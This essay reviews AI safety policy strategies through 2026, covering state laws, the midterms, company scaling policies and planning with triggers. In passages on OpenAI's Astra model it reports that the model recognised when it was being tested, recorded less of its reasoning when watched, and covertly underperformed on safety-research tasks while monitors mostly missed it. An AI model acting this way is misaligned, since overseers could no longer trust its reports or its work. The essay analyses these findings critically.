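Events in Washington this September bear on both accounts. In the Hindustan Times article, policy adviser Sam Silverman said that most politicians were hearing from an AI researcher for the first time. That is one person's impression, but it is hard to reconcile with Leicht's description of politicians who have heard it all before. On 30 September, Kokotajlo testified at the invitation of a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley, a Republican. According to Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he told senators that the leading companies were racing towards superintelligence and that he saw about a 50 per cent chance that they would automate AI research by the end of 2028.

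So the expert briefing was dormant in 2025, not obsolete. But demand for it returned after a break-in and a resignation, which is closer to Leicht's account than to Alfour's. Leicht had allowed that an accident could restore political interest, and only warned advocates not to rely on one. Leicht was also writing mostly about senior decision-makers, while Alfour was writing about ordinary legislators. The state-law campaigners can settle the matter for their own state by asking ten legislators what they have heard about AI risk before planning any briefings.

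### From SB 1047 to three state laws

SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the attorney general sue over serious harm. When Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, he objected that it covered models based on their size and cost instead of how risky their use was. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later signed SB 53, which also covers models based on size. Either he had changed his mind or his stated objection had not been decisive. The bills differed more in what they required. Scott Wiener, who wrote both, kept the publishing and reporting duties in SB 53 but dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement.

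New York followed a similar path. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act, written by Assembly member Alex Bores, and in December 2025 Transformer reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was trying to turn it into something like California's SB 53. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires the annual independent audits that California had given up.

Much of SB 1047 became law within two years of the veto, though in weaker form and spread over three states. The veto ended one version of the strategy, and supporters were right to adapt the strategy instead of dropping it.

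All three governors were Democrats, and two of them resisted the stronger bill, so a governor's party is only a rough guide to whether he or she will support a strong bill. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats gained six governorships in November, giving them 30, and took full control of six more states. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The state-law campaigners now have more states to choose from, but they still need to ask each governor what he or she would sign.

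### The fight over federal preemption

State laws can substitute for a missing federal law only while Congress lets them stand. In 2025, an attempt to suspend them through a moratorium collapsed unexpectedly. On a Monday, Senator Blackburn said she had reached a deal on the moratorium with Senator Ted Cruz. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts its writer's public remark at the time that AI safety groups kept losing every major policy fight. Less than 24 hours later, Blackburn had abandoned the deal and the moratorium had failed.

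Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up an AI Litigation Task Force, according to Frazier's *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act* (2025). It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026).

In that article Blair Levin, a former official at the Federal Communications Commission, predicted a standoff in which Democrats would refuse to pass a bill that broadly overrode state laws and Trump would be unlikely to sign one that left them in place. That would hurt people who want a federal law but help the state-law campaigners, who need Congress to do nothing. The obstacles that make a federal safety law hard to pass also protect state laws from being overridden. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*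 likewise describes a congressional override as far less likely than before. State laws still face some danger before January. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Democrats feared Republicans would use the last weeks of the old Congress to push through their own bill.

Evan Swarztrauber, a former federal adviser, told Broadband Breakfast that Congress might accept an override of state law limited to safety testing. If the same bill created strong federal testing, the campaigners would lose their state law but gain most of what they wanted it for. Their fifth assumption should therefore be that Congress does not override the law without replacing it with something as good.

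The state laws also put some pressure on Congress. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that after Newsom signed SB 53, a software industry association argued that Congress should advance a national framework. Leicht had expected state victories to make later federal work harder. So far, the state laws seem to have given companies a reason to want federal legislation, though not necessarily strong legislation.

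### What the midterms showed

Two networks of political committees fought over AI policy. Their results, as reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* with two races still uncalled, were:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Prominent backers | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen, other technology investors |
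| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |

A larger share of the industry network's candidates won, but many of them were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks largely stayed out of the general election after the primaries. Neither can therefore take much credit for the Democratic victory. Candidates also did not always agree with the networks that supported them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's funders opposed.

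The clearest contest was over Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reported that the industry's first attacks had raised his profile. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost the primary in June. This lends some support to Leicht's warning that state victories provoke organised opposition. But Wiener won a seat in the House, as did Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. One loss and two wins are too few to conclude that writing a state AI law either helps or ruins a career.

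It is also unclear how much AI affected the vote for Congress. In one poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but more voters said the same of other issues, including corruption and the cost of living (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*). When another poll let voters name their single most important issue, under 0.5 per cent chose AI or data centres and 22 per cent chose the economy (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). The two results are compatible, because a voter can care about AI and still care more about prices. Leicht's point about priorities therefore still held 19 months after he made it.

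Politicians may act on AI anyway if they believe it moves votes. Hashim and colleagues found that Democratic guidance for advertisements mentioned AI or data centres in almost half of the key House races. They also noted that gun control and abortion have never been among most voters' top five issues, yet people who vote solely on one of those issues can swing an election.

Votes against data centres are even weaker evidence. Hashim counted more than 30 successful ballot measures the morning after the election. Twenty-one of the measures that passed were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*. Someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity bills has expressed no view on whether officials should test models for dangerous capabilities. A company could satisfy that voter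 by building the data centre in another country, without reducing the danger from its models.

### What Congress can do about the veto

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law setting safety rules for frontier models, and Democrats disagreed about what one should contain. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Trahan has drafted a separate bill that would make developers liable for harm their AI systems cause through conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence.

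Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the most developed proposal. It would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new models. Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-author, Obernolte, has not accepted the changes and that she may go ahead without him. The changes make the bill stronger but harder to pass, since it still needs the support of four Republican senators and a Republican president. Trahan argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that Democrats can't wait until 2028.

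Some useful actions need fewer people to agree. A committee majority is enough to hold hearings and demand documents. House Democrats have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. Companies can ignore a request, but from January these Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas. For campaigners who want officials to learn of dangers early, requests backed by subpoena power may achieve part of what their law would do, and sooner.

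Congress can also put a measure into a bill the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Chip export controls may take this route, and their history suggests that the party in power is a poor basis for judging a strategy. Lintz lowered the rating of export controls a little in January 2025 for technical reasons. The political trouble came in December 2025, when Trump's administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. By 11 May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Lau and colleagues report that the leaders of both parties in the House now support adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. Export controls thus depend less on the midterms than most AI policies do, but they have depended a good deal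 on who has access to the president.

### Britain, the EU and the Manchester Compact

Lintz thought work with the EU and the UK had become less promising because Trump was unlikely to copy European rules and European governments feared retaliation. The EU has since delayed and scaled back its AI Act. In Britain a promised AI bill has stalled, even though 89 per cent of the public want an independent regulator with real powers, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

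On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek this "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

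The G20 works by consensus, so Burnham needs both the United States and China to agree. American agreement depends on Trump, which makes the compact the kind of plan Lintz warned about unless Britain designs it with Trump in mind. Britain could go ahead with a smaller group, but the United States, home to most leading AI companies, would then be free to ignore the agreement. G20 declarations are not legally binding, so governments would still have to turn the principles into law.

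Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If Burnham keeps to that order, Trump could delay a British law by not agreeing to the compact. People who want British legislation should press for the bill and the compact to proceed at the same time.

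### The early-2025 judgements against the record

| Judgement in early 2025 | By December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lintz: national law in the style of SB 1047 less likely to work | None has passed, but the votes are closer and a veto is still possible | Dormant, now reviving |
| Lintz: appeals to the American Left less useful in the near term | Democrats will control both chambers from January | Right for two years; the strategy has revived |
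| Lintz: work with the EU and UK less promising | EU rules delayed, British bill stalled, compact proposed | Right so far; the strategy is dormant |
| Lintz: proposals Republicans could support more promising | Several Republicans in Congress want rules; the White House stopped Utah's bill | Right about Congress, wrong so far about the White House |
| Leicht: expert briefings finished | Senators sought expert testimony after the summer's incidents | Too strong; the strategy was dormant |
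| Leicht: voters do not make AI safety a priority | Under 0.5 per cent named AI or data centres as their top issue | Still true |
| Leicht: little hope that Democrats would prioritise AI safety in 2026 or 2028 | Party leaders promise to make AI a priority in the new Congress | Wrong for 2026 |
| Leicht: state wins would damage later efforts | Three laws passed, Bores lost, Wiener and Rutinel won | Mostly untested |

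One election can't show whether Lintz was wrong to give Democrats a 20 per cent chance of winning the Senate, since events with that probability happen one time in five. Multiplying the House and Senate odds to get a 14 per cent chance of Democrats winning both would have been a mistake, because a year good enough for them to win the Senate would almost certainly give them the House too. The real figure was therefore close to 20 per cent. That was low enough to justify stopping expensive work on a national law, but high enough to justify keeping the drafts and contacts. Lintz warned against alienating the Left because Democrats might return to power.

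Only plans tied to a particular office-holder became clearly obsolete. Nobody could build on Biden's executive order after Trump revoked it, and a plan for a Democratic administration in 2025 could no longer be carried out. A strategy that needs a Democratic president, but not in a particular year, is dormant until at least January 2029 if one's forecast of AI progress leaves time to wait.

SB 53 has so far been a weak test of Leicht's warning about state laws. It exempts start-ups from most of its duties, so it was unlikely to produce the stories he feared about small companies driven out of business, though a broader law might. Hashim's prediction will be easier to judge. If no strong bill has reached Trump by the summer of 2027, Hashim was too optimistic about Congress. If one has, Trump will have to sign or veto it.

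## A full check of one strategy: gaining time through company commitments

If Trump vetoes a strong federal bill, a lot will still depend on what AI companies promise to do, because laws like SB 53 mostly hold a company to a safety plan it wrote itself. In 2024, such promises were the first step in some AI safety researchers' plan for surviving advanced AI. *Have we already lost?* (April 2026), a series of LessWrong posts, describes the plan and examines what became of it. Its author had worked on an early blog post about responsible scaling policies, also called frontier safety policies. These documents state what a company will do when its models reach dangerous capabilities.

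The author remembers the plan of mid-2024 as having three steps:

1. Gain time. Companies would promise to stop at certain danger points unless they had the right safeguards. A less attractive way to gain time was for a careful company to get many months ahead and then spend its lead on safety.
2. Build AI systems that can do useful research, and keep them under control. The methods of control could be improvised, as long as they worked on systems that made researchers two or three times as productive.
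3. Turn that research into technical and policy solutions for superintelligence.

The third step got the least attention, and many people hoped to improvise it.

The author states four assumptions behind the plan:

- Nobody could halt AI development soon, but there might be enough political will for conditional promises.
- Researchers could not solve the alignment problem in time without help from AI.
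- Relatively weak AI systems could do much of the work.
- Researchers could define the problems well enough for AI to work on them, even if AI was only good at tasks whose results are easy to check.

The first step also needs some assumptions that are not on this list:

- Rivals adopt equally strict policies.
- Tests show clearly whether a model has passed a danger point.
- A company keeps its promise when that becomes expensive.
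- Governments step in before the safeguards become too difficult for one company.

One reader objected that this was the plan of people around Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, not of the whole field. The objection seems right, since the Future of Life Institute, for example, had publicly called for a pause in 2023. If the plan failed, one influential group was wrong, and other groups' strategies need their own checks.

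### What the first policies promised

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023. The policy defined "AI Safety Levels", each with its own safeguards. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and theft. The policy described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

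Anthropic (2026) later explained how it had expected this to help. Its staff would treat safeguards as a condition for launching a model, and other companies would copy the policy. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act. By the time the safeguards became too hard for one company to implement alone, governments would be ready to help.

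The plan depended heavily on the other companies stopping too, because a company that stops alone gains the world little time. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and stops for six. Its rivals catch up after three months and carry on, so the next advance comes only about three months late.

### How other companies' versions differed

Other companies did copy the idea. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies.

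The copies were weaker, however. The LessWrong series rates OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies as the best after Anthropic's, but much less strict about when a company may keep deploying a model. Many of the other policies never mention withdrawing a model, and the series says xAI had plausibly broken its own policy by early 2026.

In 2025, OpenAI added a clause under which it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). The clause is understandable for a company that fears losing customers. But if every company has one, a single careless competitor can release all of them from their promises.

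### What Anthropic changed in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 and dropped the pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. It gave three main reasons:

- The tests were ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.
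- Governments had acted slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company. RAND had described the level of security needed against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

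The plan's biggest problem was that the tests were ambiguous. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway. That was practical when the safeguard was a filter for questions about biological weapons, but few companies would stop training for months because of a possible danger. Anthropic also admits its uncertainty made it harder to persuade anyone else to act.

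The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress toward them.

Non-binding goals can still lead companies to do useful work. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that would find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The deadline was January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished in October. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and it would not have had to stop anything if it had missed the goal.

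Critics saw the new policy as a retreat. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed it among the reasons to question what kind of company Anthropic is, alongside deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei replied with his own list of decisions, including supporting SB 53 and delaying the Mythos model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that those decisions had required sacrifices but thought other considerations had forced some of them.

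Defenders point out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic adds that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have been less honest. Both points are fair, but the first also counts against the plan, because a promise that lapses when rivals don't match it cannot slow a race, even if the company makes it sincerely.

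Anthropic has also begun revising its policy more often. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between February and July 2026. Frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes this fast, but rivals and governments can hardly plan around a document that changes every four to six weeks.

The early policies did have one lasting effect, on legislation. Anthropic and GovAI both credit them with influencing SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules, which a company cannot revise by itself. But the state laws did not turn the original promise to pause into a legal duty.

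### The pauses that did happen

Companies slowed down in 2026, but only for weeks and on terms they set themselves. In August, OpenAI paused training of its latest models for two weeks and resumed under tighter controls. Rodriguez reports that the company had found its new model, Astra, to be extremely good at hacking. This was close to the scenario in the 2024 plan, since the company found a danger through testing and stopped to improve its security.

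Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted this. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to develop successors. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up.

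The training delay matters most for the plan because a company can keep improving models that it does not release. The 14-day limit is weaker than it sounds if researchers can use the previous model in the meantime. Six weeks is also a short time for the second step. Even if AI made researchers three times as productive, they would do only 18 weeks' worth of ordinary work.

These delays are some evidence that a company will give up part of its lead without a binding promise, but poor evidence that it would do so for long enough, or when a rival was about to overtake it.

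### Getting research out of AI systems

The second step has gone better. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which suggests that AI can now speed up research by roughly the amount the plan needed. But METR measured progress in making AI more capable. The plan needed the same help with safety research, which may not speed up by as much.

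In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in matched coding tasks when the work was described as safety research, and about 16 per cent when it was described as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap. The low scores seemed to be linked to the model's ethical doubts about some tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, so the problem may be fixable. If it isn't, AI may speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

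The assumption about defining problems has held only for the easier problems. Anthropic could automate the search for ways around its filters because a filter either blocks a request or does not. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system much smarter than people would obey them. In September, Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, said the company did not yet have a plan for ensuring that such a system would obey people.

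So the third step has barely begun. The assumption that researchers could not solve alignment without AI's help still looks reasonable, since the ambitious research programmes of 2024 had not succeeded by April. These included mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. But their lack of success doesn't show that AI will solve the problem. On the policy half of the step, some laws have been drafted and passed, but without relying on a surge of AI research.

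### What went better than expected

This kind of check can easily be unfair to a plan. It covers only assumptions whose failure would hurt the plan, so the results can lower a planner's opinion of it but can hardly improve that opinion. The planner has to look separately for unexpected developments that help the plan.

An invented example shows how much difference this can make. In 2024, a planner gives a 50 per cent chance that companies will keep their promises and a 40 per cent chance that a safety-minded company will be among the leaders. If the plan needs both and they are independent, its chance of success is 20 per cent. By 2026, the first chance has fallen to 10 per cent and the second has risen to 90 per cent, so the plan's chance of success is 9 per cent. A planner who updated only the first chance would put it at 4 per cent.

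*Have we already lost?* answered no, and found some good news. In 2024, many people doubted that Anthropic could keep up with richer competitors, but by April 2026 it was level with OpenAI. In November, Mowshowitz's *AI #194* introduced Anthropic's Fable 5.2 as the most powerful model in the world. *Have we already lost?* also noted that most government AI safety institutes and company safety teams had survived, and that real dangers such as Mythos's hacking ability had made the risks easier to explain to people who had dismissed abstract arguments. It even saw a benefit in America's quarrels with Europe, because European governments might now be readier to oppose a reckless American project.

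The other main surprise was that improvised safety methods had worked on more capable models than some people expected. In April, the author thought the written reasoning of at least OpenAI's models was still fairly honest and useful for monitoring, and the author had seen no attempts at sabotage inside the companies.

That good news is now less reassuring. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, OpenAI's tests showed misaligned outcomes on one computer-use benchmark falling from 18.8 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent with Astra, but the company also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. This leaves the planner less sure of Astra's improved behaviour than the benchmark suggests. In April, one reader had already doubted that the absence of scheming was reassuring, because scheming did not appear in Kokotajlo's scenario until AI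 became more capable.

Anthropic's success also has drawbacks. The author thinks that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, and that the safety community barely exists outside it. Other readers called this an exaggeration, although one thought it plausible for technical work. If the claim is even partly true, the people best able to judge whether Anthropic keeps its promises increasingly work there.

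### Back one developer, or press them all to stop

In the autumn of 2026, this became an open dispute. Hiscott and Hendrycks described it as a choice between persuading developers to stop and keeping the most responsible ones in the lead.

Several people had already chosen to leave. Joe Benton moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR. He wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. David Robinson, lead writer of the Astra safety report, resigned from OpenAI over its culture, as Mowshowitz recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

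On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) urged others to follow. He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough and that their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that a company must win because its rivals are worse, and he did not expect enough regulation in time. He conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders. He was also recruiting for LawZero, his nonprofit, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

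Scott Alexander, a co-author of the 2027 scenario, argued against the wider position on 31 October in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that careful companies, employees and countries should stop regardless of what others do. Alexander supports working for a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he also wants a fallback. Under this Plan C, careful companies get ahead, pause together for as long as their lead lasts, and spend that time on alignment research with very advanced AI. Nobody could carry out Plan C if the careful people had all left.

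Plan C is close to the less attractive version of the first step in 2024. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz replied that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone, and that quitting while raising the alarm obviously works. He also thought the practical differences were smaller than they appeared, since he and Alexander both support advocating for a global pause.

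In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He wants to slow it down instead, and defends a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company leads others to adopt better practices. For example, he asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he has found that those companies then become more interested in the practice.

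Amodei admits that leading the field also speeds it up, and that the method still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz took this as a reason not to lead, because a company that races to superintelligence encourages others to do the same. By late November, a group including Hendrycks and Max Tegmark had signed a "MisAnthropic Statement" accusing Anthropic of exploiting its reputation for safety, according to Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a commentary hostile to both camps.

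The two sides differ mainly on these assumptions:

- How likely a global pause is, and how much public resignations improve the chances.
- Whether a few months of hurried research with advanced AI could solve alignment.
- Whether a careful company would really spend its lead on safety.
- Whether departures would leave the remaining companies more dangerous.
- How bad it would be to stop for too long. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers this a tiny risk compared with stopping too late.

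People also disagree on moral grounds. Someone who thinks it is simply wrong to help build something that may kill everyone will not be persuaded to stay by a slight improvement in the odds.

For people who care about the odds, hurried alignment research matters more than the others. Let *p* be the current chance of a global pause. Let *a* be the chance of a good outcome with a pause, *c* the chance without a pause but with careful developers in front, and *d* the chance with neither. Pressing everyone to stop is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a pause by more than (1 − *p*)(*c* − *d*) ÷ (*a* − *d*). The table uses invented figures, with *p* at 20 per cent. In both columns, *d* is a fifth lower than *c*.

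| | Hopeful about hurried research | Doubtful about it |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome with a pause (*a*) | 90% | 90% |
| No pause, careful developers in front (*c*) | 50% | 15% |
| No pause, careful developers gone (*d*) | 40% | 12% |
| Increase in the chance of a pause needed | 16 points | 3 points |

The evidence from 2026 supports the doubtful column. Testers couldn't say whether Astra was safe, Anthropic has no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, and the companies have gained weeks when the work may take years. But the case for resignations is weaker than the table suggests. Coxon's departure helped alert Congress, but Congress did not act, and later resignations will probably attract less attention than the first.

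It also matters who leaves. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies respond to pressure partly because they fear their staff will decide they are the bad guys. That fear disappears if everyone who might object has already left. Wiblin therefore wants some people to object from inside, others to quit and speak out, and journalists and experts to press from outside. His example is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. The bill would require the government to get a court's approval to halt a model's training, and each order would expire after 45 days. Even people who want Anthropic to lead have reason to oppose such a bill.

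Pressing for a general stop is therefore compatible with preparing a fallback, as long as different people do them. A researcher whose work mainly makes models more capable has the strongest reason to leave. Someone who runs the tests that could justify a pause has a better reason to stay, but only while the company acts on the results.

### A verdict on each step

| Step of the 2024 plan | Verdict | Response |
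|---|---|---|
| Gain time through company promises | Unsound from the start | Redesign it around laws and agreements that bind rivals too |
| Get useful research from AI systems | Sound so far, but less secure for safety work than for capabilities | Keep it, and measure the two separately |
| Turn that research into solutions | Too little work to judge | Define the problems and decide how to check the answers |

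The first step was unsound as a way to stop a race, because that required clear tests and equally strict rivals, and it never had either. The policies did lead to better safeguards and influence several laws. By the end of 2024, people could have compared the published policies and seen that rivals were not equally strict. The problem with the tests was harder to foresee, because Anthropic learned how ambiguous they were only when its models came close to the thresholds.

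The third step may also be unsound. If AI can do only research that people can easily check, more time and better models will still leave the hardest part of alignment unsolved. Researchers can start to test this by seeing whether current models can solve alignment problems with known but unpublished answers.

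## Deciding when to switch

The weakness of the AI companies' promises was visible by the end of 2024, but people who have spent years on a plan tend to interpret such evidence in the plan's favor unless they decided beforehand what would change their minds. Steps three to five of assumption-based planning help them make that decision.

### Signposts and triggers

Dewar and colleagues say the hardest part of choosing a signpost is making sure it is clear. A clear sign has to be genuine, and some signs are not. For example, a buyer who insists that an offer is final may be bluffing. Planners should therefore prefer signs that are hard to fake.

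The sign also has to be unambiguous, which is usually harder. The Army assumed that it would keep a leading role in global stability, and a workshop looked for signs that the United Nations was taking over that role. One UN intervention would prove little, and Dewar and colleagues thought that even interventions in all of the next seven conflicts would leave room for doubt. They treated each intervention as supporting evidence, to weigh against evidence on the other side. Despite a determined effort, the workshop found no single event that would settle the matter.

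Signposts for technology were easier because an enemy has to demonstrate a new weapon before deploying it, and the Army knew roughly how long that takes.

Political signposts can also work if planners make them specific enough. The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform that would be profitable only if prices stayed high. Prices depended partly on an informal agreement that Europe would buy no more than 35 per cent of its oil and gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners asked who might lead a Soviet opening to the West, and their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. The story comes from a book by Peter Schwartz, who had worked on Shell's scenarios, and such a book is more likely to include signposts that worked than ones that failed.

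A trigger adds a value, fixed in advance, at which the planner takes a stated action. The state-law campaigners might start with these three:

| Assumption | Signpost | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress does not override the law without replacing it with something as good | The text of federal bills, checked weekly | A committee approves an override without equivalent reporting duties, or one appears in a bill that Congress has to pass | Move half the staff to fighting it within a week. If it becomes law, stop the state campaign |
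| The first reports arrive before transformative AI does | The campaigners' own forecast, updated every quarter | The chance of being too late exceeds one in three at two updates in a row | Rewrite the bill so that incident reports start at once, and drop any parts that slow it down |
| The law covers the models and activities that cause harm | Every AI incident that becomes public, checked against the draft bill | The draft would not clearly have covered a serious incident | Publish new wording within 30 days |

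The break-in at Hugging Face would have set off the third trigger. The word "clearly" matters in that trigger because lawyers could argue for months about whether existing state laws covered the incident.

Requiring two updates in a row stops the campaigners from rewriting their bill every time forecasts swing, but it delays them by three months. Anyone who already accepts the November forecasts is above the one-in-three threshold and should write the faster bill from the start.

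### Shaping and hedging

A shaping action is meant to influence whether an assumption fails. The Army could protect its assumption about long-range weapons by paying for research into defeating enemy countermeasures. The campaigners could protect theirs by persuading their state's members of Congress from both parties to oppose an override.

A hedging action prepares for failure. Before oil prices fell, Shell cut the cost of its gas platform and declined to buy other oil companies at high prices. After the fall, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. It had also started designing an oil-trading system, a task that normally takes years, and had it running by the time prices collapsed. For the campaigners, the obvious hedge is a federal version of their bill.

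Nobody can afford to take every such action immediately. Dewar and colleagues sort them with two questions:

1. Will there be a warning that the assumption is failing? If so, will it come early enough to complete the action?
2. If there will be no warning, can the planners still complete the action quickly enough after the assumption fails?

If the answer to the relevant question is yes, the action can wait. Otherwise, it may be worth starting now. A separate override bill would take months to pass, so the campaigners can wait to move their staff. An override added to the annual defence bill might give them only days, so they need their draft amendment and list of senators ready beforehand.

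Hedging can also undermine shaping. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal, when it is best to stand still and look fierce because backing away to get a head start may provoke an attack. Similarly, if the campaigners announce that they would settle for a federal law, state legislators may leave the matter to Congress. The campaigners can draft the federal bill now but should be careful about who sees it.

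### Policies with a sell-by date

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, extended these ideas from a single plan to a sequence of plans. Every policy has a tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer meets its goal. The date on which those conditions arrive, which they call its sell-by date, differs from one scenario to another. The planner works in this order:

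1. State the goal precisely enough to tell when a policy misses it.
2. List the possible actions.
3. Run each one through many simulated futures and record when it stops meeting the goal.
4. For each tipping point, list the actions that would still be available.
5. Draw the possible sequences as a map and compare their costs and side effects.

The result looks like a metro map, with stations where the planner can change lines. In the paper's example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Actions A and D then work for the rest of the century in every scenario. Action B lasts only about five years, so anyone who chooses it will soon need to change again. Action C lasts the century in all but one scenario, so it is a risky choice. The dates only need to be roughly right, such as "within 50 years on average, at earliest 40 and at latest 60".

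Better training methods will soon make any fixed compute threshold out of date. A law that sets one may still be worth passing, because it may be the only law a legislature will pass this year, and a later legislature can amend it. But campaigners should avoid a law that makes later changes harder, such as one that guarantees companies the threshold will not change for ten years.

A trigger can lead to four kinds of action. Defensive actions protect the plan without changing it, corrective actions adjust it, and capitalising actions exploit an opportunity. The fourth kind, reassessing the whole plan, is for when its critical assumptions have clearly failed. Most triggers should lead to a milder response than dropping the strategy. Rewording a bill is a corrective action, for example, while a signed federal override calls for a full reassessment.

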